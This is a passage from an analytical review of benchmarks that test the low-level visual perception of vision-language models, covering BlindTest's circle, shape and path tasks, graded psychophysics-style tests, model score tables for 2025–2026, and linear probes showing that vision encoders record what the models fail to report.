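The values of $d$ range from −0.25, a clear overlap, through 0, where the circles just touch, to 0.5. With $d = 0.05$, the gap is 0.05 × 96 = 4.8 pixels, about a third of the width of a 14-pixel patch.

A gap this small can still affect the patch vectors, because the encoder receives every pixel in the patch, including the white ones. The edges of the circles curve away from each other, so the gap widens quickly. If the circles are side by side, the gap is about 9 pixels wide at 14 pixels above its narrowest point, and about 23 pixels wide at 28 pixels above it. Several patches therefore contain evidence of the gap. Simple classifiers trained on the encoders' features can tell overlapping circles from separate ones almost perfectly.

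Accuracy did not consistently improve with larger images, which should have helped if patch size were the main problem. On the largest canvas, 1,155 pixels wide, the same proportions give a gap of 14.4 pixels. GPT-4o's accuracy rose only from about 73% on the smallest images to 77% on the largest, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from about 94% to 90%. These results are not decisive, because a model that shrinks large images before encoding them would gain nothing from the extra pixels.

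The program draws circles with four diameters, 16 gaps and four orientations, which makes 256 images for each of three canvas sizes, or 768 in total. The paper's main text mistakenly gives 224 per size, which would total only 672. The appendix gives the correct figure.

These proportions also make the 50% chance level too low a baseline. The circles overlap at only five of the 16 gaps, so a model that always answers "no" to "Are the two circles overlapping?" gets 11 out of 16 right, or 68.8%. For "Are the two circles touching each other?", it gets 10 out of 16, or 62.5%. Always answering "no" therefore scores 65.6% on the whole task without using the image. GPT-4o scored 75.9%, only about ten points higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better, at 90.8%, even though it leaned towards "no".

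Accuracy was lowest when the circles were touching or nearly touching. But GPT-4o still made mistakes when the gap was half a diameter, which is 48 pixels in the example. Its accuracy also depended on how the program arranged the circles. On the largest canvas, it got 91.4% right when one circle was above the other and 71.1% when they were on a diagonal. The question was the same in both cases, so misunderstanding it can't explain the difference.

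### Moving the shapes apart

The most informative control changes the spacing between the shapes and keeps the questions the same. When Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues pulled the interlaced shapes apart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 66% to 100% on circles and from 78% to 100% on pentagons. Claude 3 Sonnet started at 1.9% on pentagons and gained 91 percentage points. These models could evidently count to nine and understand the question, but they made mistakes when the outlines crossed.

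Putting three spaces between neighbouring letters also raised accuracy, by 21 points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 13 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 95%. In only 12 of its 40 remaining errors did it name a neighbouring letter, and in 15 others it answered "g" when the letter was "q".

The control for the path task used straighter paths. In the original maps, the program continues a path straight ahead with a probability of about one third at each step. Raising this to 0.9 gives paths with fewer turns and crossings, and it improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by about 30 points but GPT-4o's by only 2. On the original maps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell sharply as the number of paths per station increased, from 93% with one to 58% with two and 23% with three.

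The paper concludes that models can solve most of the tasks when there is enough space, which is true of the two Claude models on interlaced shapes but too strong as a general claim. GPT-4o improved by only 22 points when the pentagons were separated, and LLaVA-OneVision 72B, the best open model, counted separated circles correctly 72% of the time.

Closeness doesn't explain the grid results either. In a grid with four columns on a 500-pixel canvas, the vertical lines are 125 pixels apart, or almost nine patches. Yet the four models counted both the rows and the columns correctly in only 34% of empty grids. When every cell contained a word, the figure was 60%, although the lines were in the same places. The paper suggests that models are more used to tables with text. The words may also give a model something to count in each cell, since reading text is one of the things it does best. Either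 way, with empty grids the models seem to have trouble keeping track of many identical parts, rather than seeing narrow gaps.

### Line width, colour and wording

Line width made little difference. Claude 3 Sonnet counted crossings correctly in 45.2% of images with thin lines and 41.6% of those with lines twice as thick. On nested squares, thicker lines raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 5 points and lowered GPT-4o's by about 6.

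Colour affected results on the circle task more than the paper suggests. Switching from magenta and blue circles to red and black ones cut GPT-4o's error rate from 23.9% to 13.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 9.1% to 3.3%. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues describe the effect as minimal because accuracy changed by at most 10.8 points for GPT-4o and 5.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but those changes are large compared with the number of errors. Of the four colour pairs tested, both models did worst on magenta and blue, the pair the benchmark uses, so the published scores on this task are somewhat lower than they would be with other colours.

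The same may be true of wording. The paper's main results come from two wordings per task, with no attempt to find the best one. On most tasks the choice hardly mattered. But on the circle task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95.2% when the question used "touching" and 86.5% when it used "overlapping". The two questions have different right answers when the circles just touch, but only 6.25% of the images show this, so they can't account for the whole 8.7-point difference.

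More elaborate prompts did not help. Asking GPT-4o to describe the image in detail before answering lowered its accuracy on circles from 72.7% to 65.6%, and showing it two solved examples lowered accuracy to 68.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 90.5% with the description and to 77.9% with the examples. But on LazyBench, describing the image first had helped LLaVA-1.5 considerably. A description can mention a detail that has a name, such as an open mouth, but is less likely to show whether a gap is 4.8 pixels wide or zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also failed when asked to redraw the images in code, often producing the wrong number of shapes or crossings.

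A thorough search for better prompts could raise scores by several points on some tasks, as the difference between "touching" and "overlapping" suggests. It is unlikely to close the whole gap on interlaced shapes, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored perfectly on the same plain questions once the shapes were apart. A good prompt might recover more on grids, which had no spacing control.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also tested two "slow-thinking" models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Thinking averaged 71.6%, compared with 72.8% for the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash, and was 8 points worse on line crossings. QVQ, an open reasoning model, averaged 11.7 points less than its ordinary counterpart, Qwen2-VL. Both models reasoned only in text, and writing more text will not correct a miscount of the circles.

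### How well people would do

BlindTest has no human baseline. The paper assumes that people would score 100% and remarks that a five-year-old could solve the tasks. A perfect score is a reasonable guess for most of the images, but volunteers missed 4.3% of the questions in MMVP, which also looks easy.

Some BlindTest images would probably cause human errors too. Counting three tangled paths takes patience, and people could disagree about whether circles that share a single point are touching. This hardly mattered in 2024, when the models made many more errors. Disagreement about touching circles could explain at most 6.25 of the 13.3 points by which the four models' average fell short of perfect on that task. It matters now because the best models score above 97%. Without human data, it is unclear whether those models are slightly worse or slightly better than people at these tasks.

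### The Olympic rings

Some wrong answers seem to come from familiarity with a well-known image rather than from poor vision. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered "5" in 383 of 384 trials on images of six to nine interlaced circles (192 images, each with two wordings of the question). The paper's main text gives this rate, 99.74%, as a share of Gemini's wrong answers, but it matches the share of all its answers on those images. Claude 3 Sonnet answered "5" 64% of the time. The obvious explanation is the Olympic logo, which has five interlaced rings in two rows.

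The open models probably did the same. Five of the eight that Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested scored exactly 20.00% on this task. Each count from five to nine appears equally often, so a model that always gives the same one of these counts would score 20.00%.

No famous logo has five interlaced pentagons, and Gemini answered "5" for only 11% of the images with six to nine pentagons. Its accuracy on pentagons was still only 24.2%, barely better than its 20.3% on circles. Familiarity with the logo seems to have determined which wrong answer Gemini gave for circles, while difficulty in counting interlaced shapes lowered its accuracy on both.

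Moving the shapes apart is a second way to distinguish the two causes. The Claude models did much better with this change, which suggests that they had trouble with crossing outlines. Gemini did not consistently improve. It still tended to mistake the separated circles, which remained in two rows, for the Olympic logo.

Familiarity has a less consistent effect on how accurately models identify letters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the circled letter correctly 94% of the time in "Subdermatoglyphic" and 78% in the random string, as one would expect if knowing the word helps. GPT-4o did worse on the word (64%) than on the random string (81%).

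### Familiar things with a part added

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, ICLR 2026) directly tests the effect of expectation. Two of its authors also worked on BlindTest. The researchers change the number of parts in something familiar and ask the model to count them. One image shows an Adidas-like logo with four stripes instead of three. Others show animals with an extra leg, or altered flags, chess sets and game boards.

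In these images, the expected answer differs from the correct one. A model that merely perceived the stripes poorly would sometimes count too many and sometimes too few, whereas a model relying on memory would keep answering "three". The models mostly gave the expected answer, and they averaged only 17% on the counting questions. Removing the backgrounds raised accuracy by about 21 points, which also suggests that recognising the subject was part of the problem.

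The test does not completely rule out poor sight. A model might fall back on memory because it can't see the stripes well enough to count them, much as a person reading a blurred sign guesses the most likely word. Poor sight is a less plausible explanation if the model counts the plain shapes in BlindTest almost perfectly but still miscounts the stripes on a logo, as some models did by 2026.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

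Developers now report BlindTest scores alongside other benchmarks, usually under the name "VLMsAreBlind". The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares a model from the Chinese technology company ByteDance with competing models, which ByteDance tested itself in April 2025. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) does the same for a later generation and adds the bias test.

| Model | Report | BlindTest | *Vision Language Models are Biased* |
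|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 50.4% | |
| OpenAI o1 | 2025 | 57.0% | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 69.0% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 84.3% | |
| Seed1.5-VL | 2025 | 92.1% | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2026 | 77.2% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2026 | 84.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2026 | 97.5% | 50.6% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 2026 | 98.6% | 77.4% |

GPT-4o's score is almost the same as the 50.2% in the original paper, so the two sets of results are probably comparable. Within two years, the best average rose from 77.8% to 98.6%. The title "Vision language models are blind" no longer describes the best models, at least on the paper's own images.

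Progress has been uneven, though. In ByteDance's test, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.2%, slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in 2024. Many small models also still score poorly. In April 2026, Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, a web page that collects published results, listed the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL at 61.9% and GPT-5 Nano at 40.2%. But Seed2.0 Mini, the cheapest model in its family, scored 93.1%, according to ByteDance Seed's results page, *Seed2.0*.

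These reports give only an overall score, so they don't show which tasks the models have solved, but the overall score does limit how low any one row's score could be. If ByteDance averaged the eight rows as the original paper did, Seed2.0 Pro's overall score of 98.6% leaves a total shortfall of 8 × 1.4 = 11.2 points. Even if all of that came from one row, the model would have scored 88.8% on it. The same calculation puts Gemini 3 Pro at 80% or better on every row.

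ByteDance may instead have counted every question equally. Line crossings would then carry the most weight, since they make up 1,800 of the 3,924 images. In that case, Seed2.0 Pro must have scored at least 97% on line crossings and 93% on the two circles, but it could have scored as low as 54% on the 120 images of nested squares. Whichever method ByteDance used, Seed2.0 Pro has nearly or completely solved line crossings and overlapping circles, the two tasks that seemed to fit the 2024 paper's title best. The overall scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are too low to infer much about individual tasks this way.

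All four 2026 models in the table scored lower on the bias test than on BlindTest. Gemini 3 Pro got 97.5% on BlindTest but only 50.6% on altered versions of familiar things, so its errors on the altered versions probably come more from expectation than from poor vision. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 show even larger gaps, but they also made many errors on plain shapes, so both causes may contribute. An updated table from later in 2026, also on ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0* page, lists bias test scores of 73.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80.6% for a new version of Seed2.0 Lite, and 42.8% for GPT-5.4. It no longer includes BlindTest, presumably because several models were already close to the maximum score.

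### Training on similar drawings

Developers can easily train models on drawings like BlindTest's because the code that generates them has been public since 2024 and can produce unlimited drawings with correct answers attached. A developer could train on a million pairs of circles without including a single image from the benchmark, and a check for copied test images would not detect this.

In the first attempt at this, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained Bunny, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on between 10,000 and 100,000 drawings of two circles, but its accuracy never rose above 37%. A separate document, *Appendix for: Vision language models are blind*, breaks down the results by distance and shows why. After training on 10,000 drawings, Bunny was right on every image with a clear overlap but on at most 17% of those with a gap of a tenth of a diameter or more, so it was answering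 "yes" to almost everything.

The paper takes this as a sign that training on the task is not straightforward. But half of the training drawings had the answer "no", so a model that always answered "yes" could not have reached Bunny's near-zero error on the training set. Something must have differed between training and testing, perhaps how the program drew the images or how it presented the questions. The result is weak evidence of what better-run training could achieve.

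The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* describes how ByteDance's developers trained their model on similar material. They used programs to generate more than 20,000 visual puzzles, removed overlaps with existing puzzle benchmarks, and rewarded the model for correct answers. They also made pairs of vector drawings that differed in a property such as line width or object size, and trained the model to find the differences. They said they wanted the model to perceive subtle differences, which is the ability BlindTest measures.

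Benchmark scores suggest that such targeted training accounts for much of the improvement. Seed1.5-VL scored 92.1% on BlindTest when it reasoned before answering and 90.8% when it did not, so better reasoning while answering can't be the main cause. General ability doesn't explain the improvement well either, because GPT-5.2 beat Seed2.0 Pro by 11 points on the image version of ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of abstract visual puzzles, but scored 14 points lower on BlindTest.

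The third comparison is with MMVP, the benchmark of CLIP-blind pairs, which uses photographs. Seed1.5-VL (without reasoning) scored 40 points higher than GPT-4o on BlindTest, but both scored 70.7% on MMVP. Seed1.5-VL was much better at judging drawn shapes, but no better overall at questions about photographs, such as which way a dog is facing. Seed2.0 Pro's abilities seem similarly uneven, since it scored only 36.8% on VisFactor, another benchmark of visual perception.

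A model that has learned from synthetic drawings to judge whether two circles overlap has gained a real skill, which may be useful for reading diagrams, but it is not yet known how far that skill extends. A tester could find out by changing what BlindTest's program draws. Replacing the circles with ellipses, or the white background with a photograph, would leave the right answers unchanged. If the model still scored near 98%, it would have learned something general about overlap. A drop to 80% would mean that much of the improvement was specific to the original drawings.

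## Graded tests taken from the study of human vision

BlindTest's program can set the gap between two circles to any value, but an average score doesn't show how accuracy changes as the gap grows. Researchers who study human vision usually report accuracy across the whole range. In psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical quantities to what people perceive, an experimenter changes one quantity in small steps and records how often a viewer is right at each step. Since 2025, several groups have given VLMs tests based at least partly on this method.

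### What a graded curve can distinguish

Suppose a program tilts photographs by 2° to 45°, half clockwise and half anticlockwise, and a vision-language model has to say which way each one leans. The figures in this table are invented. Each cell gives the percentage of right answers on clockwise tilts, then on anticlockwise tilts.

| Tilt | Viewer with a threshold | Viewer who guesses | Viewer who always answers "clockwise" |
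|---|---|---|---|
| 2° | 55 / 53 | 51 / 48 | 100 / 0 |
| 5° | 66 / 68 | 49 / 52 | 100 / 0 |
| 10° | 87 / 89 | 50 / 51 | 100 / 0 |
| 20° | 99 / 98 | 52 / 49 | 100 / 0 |
| 45° | 100 / 100 | 48 / 50 | 100 / 0 |

The viewer with a threshold does little better than chance on small tilts and almost perfectly on large ones. The threshold is the tilt at which accuracy passes an agreed level, often 75% when there are two possible answers, so here it is about 7°. This viewer's errors come from the limits of eyesight. The guesser and the viewer with a fixed answer both average about 50% at every tilt, and they can be distinguished only by splitting the results by direction. If a curve rises but levels off at 80%, the cause is probably something other than eyesight, such as a misunderstood question, because a 45° tilt is easy to see.

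As in BlindTest, no one has to name the steps, but someone still has to decide that tilt is worth testing. A graded test therefore measures a suspected weakness more finely, but it is not strictly a search free of verbal hypotheses.

### Tilted photographs

Orientation was among the hardest patterns for CLIP-type encoders in MMVP, but those questions asked which way an animal or a bus faced. *DistortBench* (Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar, 2026) includes the tilt of the whole picture among 27 kinds of distortion, most of which are kinds of blur, noise, compression or colour change. Each distortion was applied at five strengths to 100 photographs, making 13,500 images. Of these, 1,000 are rotated by 2°, 5°, 10°, 20° or 45° in either direction.

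Each question offers four combinations of a distortion and a strength, such as "Gaussian blur – Level 3 (Moderate)". One wrong option names the right distortion at the wrong strength, and the other two name different distortions. A model that notices a tilt but can't judge its size should therefore get about half the rotation questions right, and a model that notices nothing should get a quarter. The 18 models averaged 60%, with some above 80% and others below 40%. Three people with imaging experience, deciding by majority vote, got all 16 of their scored rotation questions right. A perfect result on 16 questions is consistent with a true accuracy as low as 79%, so it does not prove that people beat the best models.

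A model could also do well here without distinguishing clockwise from anticlockwise rotation. If the program picks the other distortions at random, the opposite rotation is an option in only about one question in 13. Rotating a rectangular photograph leaves empty wedges at the corners unless the program crops or fills them, so a model might infer the angle from the wedges instead of the scene.

Goyal and colleagues report accuracy by strength for all 27 distortions together, so there is no separate curve for rotation. The combined curves do not rise steadily:

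| Strength | Average distance to the wrong strength offered | People | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very mild) | 2.5 levels | 61.9% | 64.7% |
| 2 (mild) | 1.75 | 53.8% | 55.7% |
| 3 (moderate) | 1.5 | 66.7% | 54.4% |
| 4 (strong) | 1.75 | 63.8% | 61.8% |
| 5 (very strong) | 2.5 | 77.2% | 73.0% |

The second column, which assumes that the program picks the wrong strength at random, probably explains much of the dip. If the right answer is level 1, the wrong strength can be anything from 2 to 5 and is often far off, but if the right answer is level 3, it is at most two levels away. The options are therefore harder to tell apart in the middle of the scale, and this effect is mixed with any effect of the distortion itself. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came closer to a threshold pattern, rising from 38.4% at level 1 to 72.9% at level 5.

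The three people found the whole test hard, averaging 60.2% individually and 65.7% by majority vote. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, scored 61.9%. People named the kind of distortion correctly 83.6% of the time but its strength only 69.9% of the time, probably in part because "mild" and "moderate" have no fixed meaning. They most clearly outperformed the models on the traces left by noise-removal software, getting five of six right while the models averaged 26.2%, barely above chance. Reasoning before answering lowered the scores of four of the five models that offer it as an option.

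### Slant judged from texture

A tiled floor seems to recede because its tiles look smaller and flatter with distance. In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs can use this cue alone. Each image shows two flat surfaces covered in polka dots that meet at a fold, which is either a ridge pointing towards the viewer or a valley pointing away. The images contain no shading, outlines or familiar objects. They cover every combination of ten slants, ten fields of view (how wide an angle the picture takes in) and the two kinds of fold. Each combination is drawn with 12 random dot patterns, which gives 2,400 images, 400 of them for testing.

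The texture directly shows an "optical slant" $\sigma$, but the question asks for the physical slant $\rho$, which also depends on the field of view $F$ and the kind of fold:

$$\rho_{\text{ridge}} = \sigma - \frac{F}{4}, \qquad \rho_{\text{valley}} = \sigma + \frac{F}{4}$$

With an optical slant of 40° and a field of view of 20°, the physical slant is 35° for a ridge and 45° for a valley. A viewer therefore has to tell whether a fold is a ridge or a valley to judge its physical slant correctly.

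People also judge slant inaccurately. In earlier experiments with regular dot patterns, their judgments averaged about 0.56 of the true slant, so they would judge a 50° slant to be about 28°. They also saw ridges as steeper than valleys of the same slant. They correctly told ridges from valleys about 86% of the time overall, but only at chance with a 5° field of view, where the texture hardly changes across the image. Despite these large errors, people's judgments increase with the true slant.

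Zhang and colleagues tested six families of open VLMs, including Gemma 3, Llama 4 and Qwen2.5-VL. Whatever the image showed, the models mostly gave one of a few answers, such as 0°, 45° and −45° (a minus sign means a valley). No image in the set has a slant of 0°. The models were about 50% accurate at telling ridges from valleys. Describing the texture cues in the prompt did not help, and neither did showing four solved examples. Moondream, a small open model, copied −23° from an example of the answer format.

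Newer models had the same problem. Among 12 further models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B answered exactly 0° for 274 of the 400 images, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered exactly −45° for 301. GPT-5.4 gave more varied answers, but its errors were still large. The true slant accounted for at most 16% of the variation in any model's answers, including Claude Opus 4.7's, and accuracy at telling ridges from valleys ranged from 46% to 58%.

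Zhang and colleagues then used a linear probe to show that the image vectors passed to the language model contained the slant, so the language model received this information but did not use it. Using the vectors averaged over each image, the probe explained 83% of the variation in true slant for Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 89% for both LLaVA-1.5 7B and PaliGemma 3B. Its estimates were also nearly continuous, with at least 333 different values for 400 images. For Qwen2.5-VL, a similar probe correctly distinguished ridges from valleys 96% of the time.

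*Anchored, Not Graded* interprets this as a failure to express a graded quantity in language. It speculates that a model trained to predict text has little reason to make its numbers vary smoothly, since it writes 42.5 as several separate pieces. That may explain the preference for round numbers, but it can't explain why the models also failed to choose between "ridge" and "valley", which requires no number. The models may never have learned to connect this kind of texture with shape.

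The effect of training on the task fits this simpler account. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL 3B had a mean error of 48.3°, slightly worse than the 42.5° from always answering 0°. After 100 passes through the 2,000 training images, this fell to 4.7°, and the model told ridges from valleys 96.8% of the time, more often than people do. The paper stresses that some clustering remained. But the model gave 171 different answers to images with 200 different true slants, and no answer more than ten times, so training had removed most of the problem, at least for this texture.

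### Following a wire and searching a scene

Berman and Deng (2025), in *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, tested models on tasks that require gathering evidence from several parts of an image. In the wiring task, a program draws a board with numbered ports and four to ten components, and the model has to identify which component the wire from a given port reaches. The task builds on BlindTest's subway maps but controls for colour. In one version every wire has its own colour, so a model can match the two ends without following the wire. In another all the wires are the same colour, and in the standard version each wire has one of five colours.

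When all the wires were the same colour, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 27% right. Berman and Deng put chance at 14.3%, based on the average of seven components, but averaging the chance over the different numbers of components gives 15.7%. Almost every model did better when each wire had its own colour. The human baseline of 99.5% on the standard version comes from a single evaluator.

The number of crossings is the most useful graded quantity. Someone tracing a wire risks switching to the wrong one wherever two wires cross, so each crossing should lower accuracy, especially when the wires look alike. This was true of OpenAI's o4-mini. When all the wires were the same colour, each extra crossing roughly halved its odds of a right answer, which would lower an accuracy of 30% to about 17%. When every wire was a different colour, each crossing lowered the odds by only about 5%. The difference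 between the two versions was somewhat larger for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the other models, crossings had no clear effect.

Accuracy also fell with the distance between port and component, but this is weaker evidence of tracing, because a model that picked a nearby component would also do worse on distant ones. Berman and Deng conclude that most of the models can't trace lines and that the evidence on the best three is inconclusive. The estimates for individual models are rough because there were only 125 single-colour images and few right answers.

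The search task uses a grid of coloured shapes, each labelled with the name of another shape. The model starts at a given shape, such as a "blue square", reads its label, finds the shape the label names, and repeats this for two, three or four steps before giving the colour of the last shape. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and a wrong step always leads to a wrong answer, its accuracy should fall from 81% with two steps to 73% with three and 66% with four. Only o4-mini showed a clear decline like this. Most models stayed near the 9% expected by chance at every length, like the guesser in the invented table. The models could evidently read the labels, because the three that Berman and Deng checked, two of them small open models, each read the top-left label correctly in all 20 images.

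Even o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not recover from wrong turns. After a mistake, the shape named in a label is missing from the grid about 30% of the time, which would tell a person to go back.

In a third task, the model has to decide whether an object made of two to six shapes reappears in another image, possibly moved, turned or resized as a whole. No model did significantly better than chance on the standard version. When the object did not move, so any difference meant "no", o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved by 12 to 17 points. The same evaluator scored 100% on the search task and on the standard version of the object task.

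### Counting the sides of a polygon

A program can also increase the number of sides of a polygon in steps. Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025), in *Forgotten Polygons*, drew about 2,000 regular polygons with three to eight sides, in many sizes, colours and rotations. They asked 13 models to name each shape and, in a separate question, to count its sides. This table shows the accuracy of three of the models, first at naming the shapes and then at counting their sides.

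| Shape | GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL 7B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Square | 97% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Pentagon | 100% / 100% | 97% / 99% | 54% / 72% |
| Hexagon | 68% / 78% | 92% / 88% | 100% / 100% |
| Heptagon | 92% / 58% | 14% / 3% | 0% / 0% |
| Octagon | 49% / 71% | 99% / 97% | 100% / 99% |

Both open models failed on heptagons, but their accuracy recovered on octagons. If poor eyesight were the main limit, octagons should be harder, since they look more like circles. Models tended to answer six or eight for seven-sided shapes, even though all of them could state in text how many sides a heptagon has. Rudman and colleagues also found that the shapes the models struggled with have the names that appear least often in books, so the models seem to be biased toward familiar categories.

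Rudman and colleagues mostly blame the vision encoder. In LLaVA-OneVision, on average 99.1% of the 20 embeddings nearest to a triangle's were also of triangles, compared with 41.1% for heptagons. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because colour and size also affect which embeddings lie close together, and an encoder can record the number of sides without grouping images by it.

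*Forgotten Polygons* labelled the sides of a heptagon with random letters and asked GPT-4o to list the letters before counting the sides, which gave an accuracy of 93%. Asked directly, GPT-4o scored 7% on the same labelled image and 22% on the unlabelled version, so the letters alone seem to have been a distraction. Asking it to reason step by step without labels gave 41%. The labels helped a great deal when the model listed them first, probably because it could then read letters instead of following an outline. Without labels, all 13 models scored 0% on an arrow placed on top of a plus sign, an unfamiliar shape with no name.

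### Broad suites and the newest models

Some larger collections take their categories from clinical tests of human vision. *The Percept-V Challenge* (2025) uses simple coloured shapes to test the seven skills in one such test, the Test of Visual Perceptual Skills, and is partly graded. All the models tested did worse on larger problems, and people did much better than the models. Kanade and Ganu also drew on clinical tests for *Do You See Me* (2025). Its 1,758 program-generated images and 2,612 questions cover seven subtasks in two and three dimensions. They made it partly because benchmarks such as MMVP do not measure how hard each image is to perceive. On another set of questions, which mix perception with reasoning, they found that 29% of a leading model's correct answers contained errors about what the image showed, which benchmarks that mark only the final answer would miss.

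Both collections start from skills that psychologists had already named, such as "spatial relationships", so the choice of topics began with words even though programs draw the images. *PerceptionBench* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese AI company Moonshot, instead starts from models' failures on existing benchmarks. Its questions test the elementary skills behind those failures. This approach can reveal a weakness that nobody predicted, but only if an existing benchmark contains a question that exposes it, and people still have to put the skill into words.

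Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, give the most recent picture, with results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most of their 2,876 questions concern text, charts and shapes. The team, based largely at ByteDance, wrote a list of abilities and then looked for images on the web to fit it, so this too is mostly a language-first search, although some of the finer topics came from failures the team had observed. Three people had to answer each question correctly, within 60 seconds, for it to be included. This table shows the abilities closest to the low-level properties in the earlier tests:

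| Ability | Questions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Seed-Evolving | Qwen-3.8-Max | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 131 | 10.7% | 26.0% | 22.9% | 27.5% |
| Relative orientation and change of viewpoint | 108 | 23.1% | 54.6% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Recognising contours | 61 | 24.6% | 49.2% | 54.1% | 68.9% |
| Mirror images | 64 | 50.0% | 70.3% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| Tracing lines | 25 | 28.0% | 68.0% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
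| Recognising shapes | 247 | 61.9% | 79.8% | 84.2% | 89.9% |
| All 2,876 questions | 2,876 | 37.2% | 58.4% | 63.9% | 65.6% |

A model gets credit if any one of three attempts is right, which makes the scores higher than ordinary accuracy. One question asks whether a cartoon fox is looking left, right, up, down or towards the observer, and GPT-6 Astra gave the same wrong answer all three times. Random guessing on each attempt would earn credit on 49% of five-option questions like this one, so GPT-6 Astra's 56.5% on orientation is less impressive than it looks if many of the questions have so few options.

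Su and colleagues removed questions that models found too easy, which pushes the scores the other way. The results therefore do not show how often GPT-6 Astra would misjudge an ordinary image. Su and colleagues do not name the models they used for this step. If GPT-5.6 Sol was one of them, its low scores could partly reflect the selection, which would make the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra look larger than it is.

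Counting is the most persistent failure in this set. Before Su and colleagues updated the results for GPT-6 Astra, there were 81 counting questions, out of 131, that no model solved in any of its three attempts. Some of these questions may also be hard for people. One asks how many rings in an image are exactly the same colour as a marked ring, and the answer is 106. A person would have to find and count almost two rings a second to finish within the time limit. Testing models and people on the same images, with the number of rings increasing in steps from five to 100, would show where models start to fail and whether people fail at the same point.

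GPT-6 Astra also still has difficulty with orientation and contours on questions that three people answered correctly. Line tracing may be closer to solved, since GPT-6 Astra missed only four of the 25 questions, but with so few questions its true score could be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. Colour and context can also help in these found images, so a fairer comparison with 2025 would use the wiring diagrams in which the wires are all the same colour. The polka-dot surface test would be worth repeating too, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 still could not tell a ridge from a valley.

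## Probes of what the vision encoder has recorded

When a VLM wrongly answers that two separate circles overlap, the vision encoder may have failed to record the gap, or the language model may have failed to use what the encoder recorded. The two papers that drew attention to such errors in 2024 disagreed about the cause. *Eyes Wide Shut?* mainly blamed the encoder, because CLIP gives the two images in a CLIP-blind pair almost the same embedding. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues blamed the language model, because they could recover the right answers from the encoder's output. The cause determines whether to improve the encoder or train the language model differently.

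### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's frozen internal features to test whether they hold a given fact. For the two-circle task, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues built one in five steps:

1. They drew 11,100 new images of two circles, spread evenly over the different distances. They used 8,880 for training, 1,110 for choosing the best version of the probe and 1,110 for the final test.
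2. They ran every image through a VLM's vision encoder without changing the encoder. In Phi-3.5, a small open VLM with a CLIP encoder, this gives 576 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers for each of five views of the image.
3. They averaged the patch vectors, which left one vector of 1,024 numbers per image.
4. They fitted a logistic regression, which learns one weight for each of the 1,024 numbers, plus a constant.
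5. They counted how often the fitted probe was right on the test images.

If $x$ is the averaged vector, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ the constant, the probe computes

$$s = w \cdot x + b$$

and answers "overlapping" if $s$ is positive and "separate" if it is negative. Take the two dogs from the earlier example, with embeddings (3, 4) for the left-facing dog and (4, 3) for the right-facing one. With weights of −1 and 1 and a constant of 0, the left-facing dog scores −3 + 4 = 1 and the right-facing dog scores −4 + 3 = −1, so the probe tells them apart.

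The restriction to a weighted sum matters because a large enough neural network could learn to compute the answer even from the raw pixels, which contain all the information about the circles. A linear probe can do very little computation of its own, so when it succeeds, the encoder has probably already put the answer into an accessible form.

### Probes on circles and crossing lines

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues probed two small VLMs, Phi-3.5 and the 0.5-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision, on two of BlindTest's tasks. The probes classified at least 99.47% of test images correctly in both tasks, or at most five errors in the 945 images of crossing lines. Probes on features taken after the adapter did just as well, so the information also reached the language model.

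The VLMs' own answers on BlindTest were far worse. The two models counted line crossings correctly 33.1% and 37.8% of the time, where guessing would give 33.3%. They scored 73.2% and 83.6% on the two-circle task, where always answering "no" would score 65.6%.

These results also count against the researchers' suspicion that late fusion causes the errors, since both encoders recorded the gap between the circles without receiving a question.

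A probe can score well by learning something specific to its training images, so the researchers also trained probes at one distance and tested them at another. A probe trained on circles that overlapped or were separated by 0.05 of a diameter was 100% accurate when the distance was 0.25. When the training and test distances were swapped, accuracy fell by at least 18%. One would expect this if the features record the size of the gap. A probe trained on gaps of −0.25 (an overlap) and 0.25 can put its dividing line almost anywhere between them. If it puts the line at 0.1, it will call a gap of 0.05 an overlap. Training on −0.05 and 0.05 forces the line close to the true boundary at zero.

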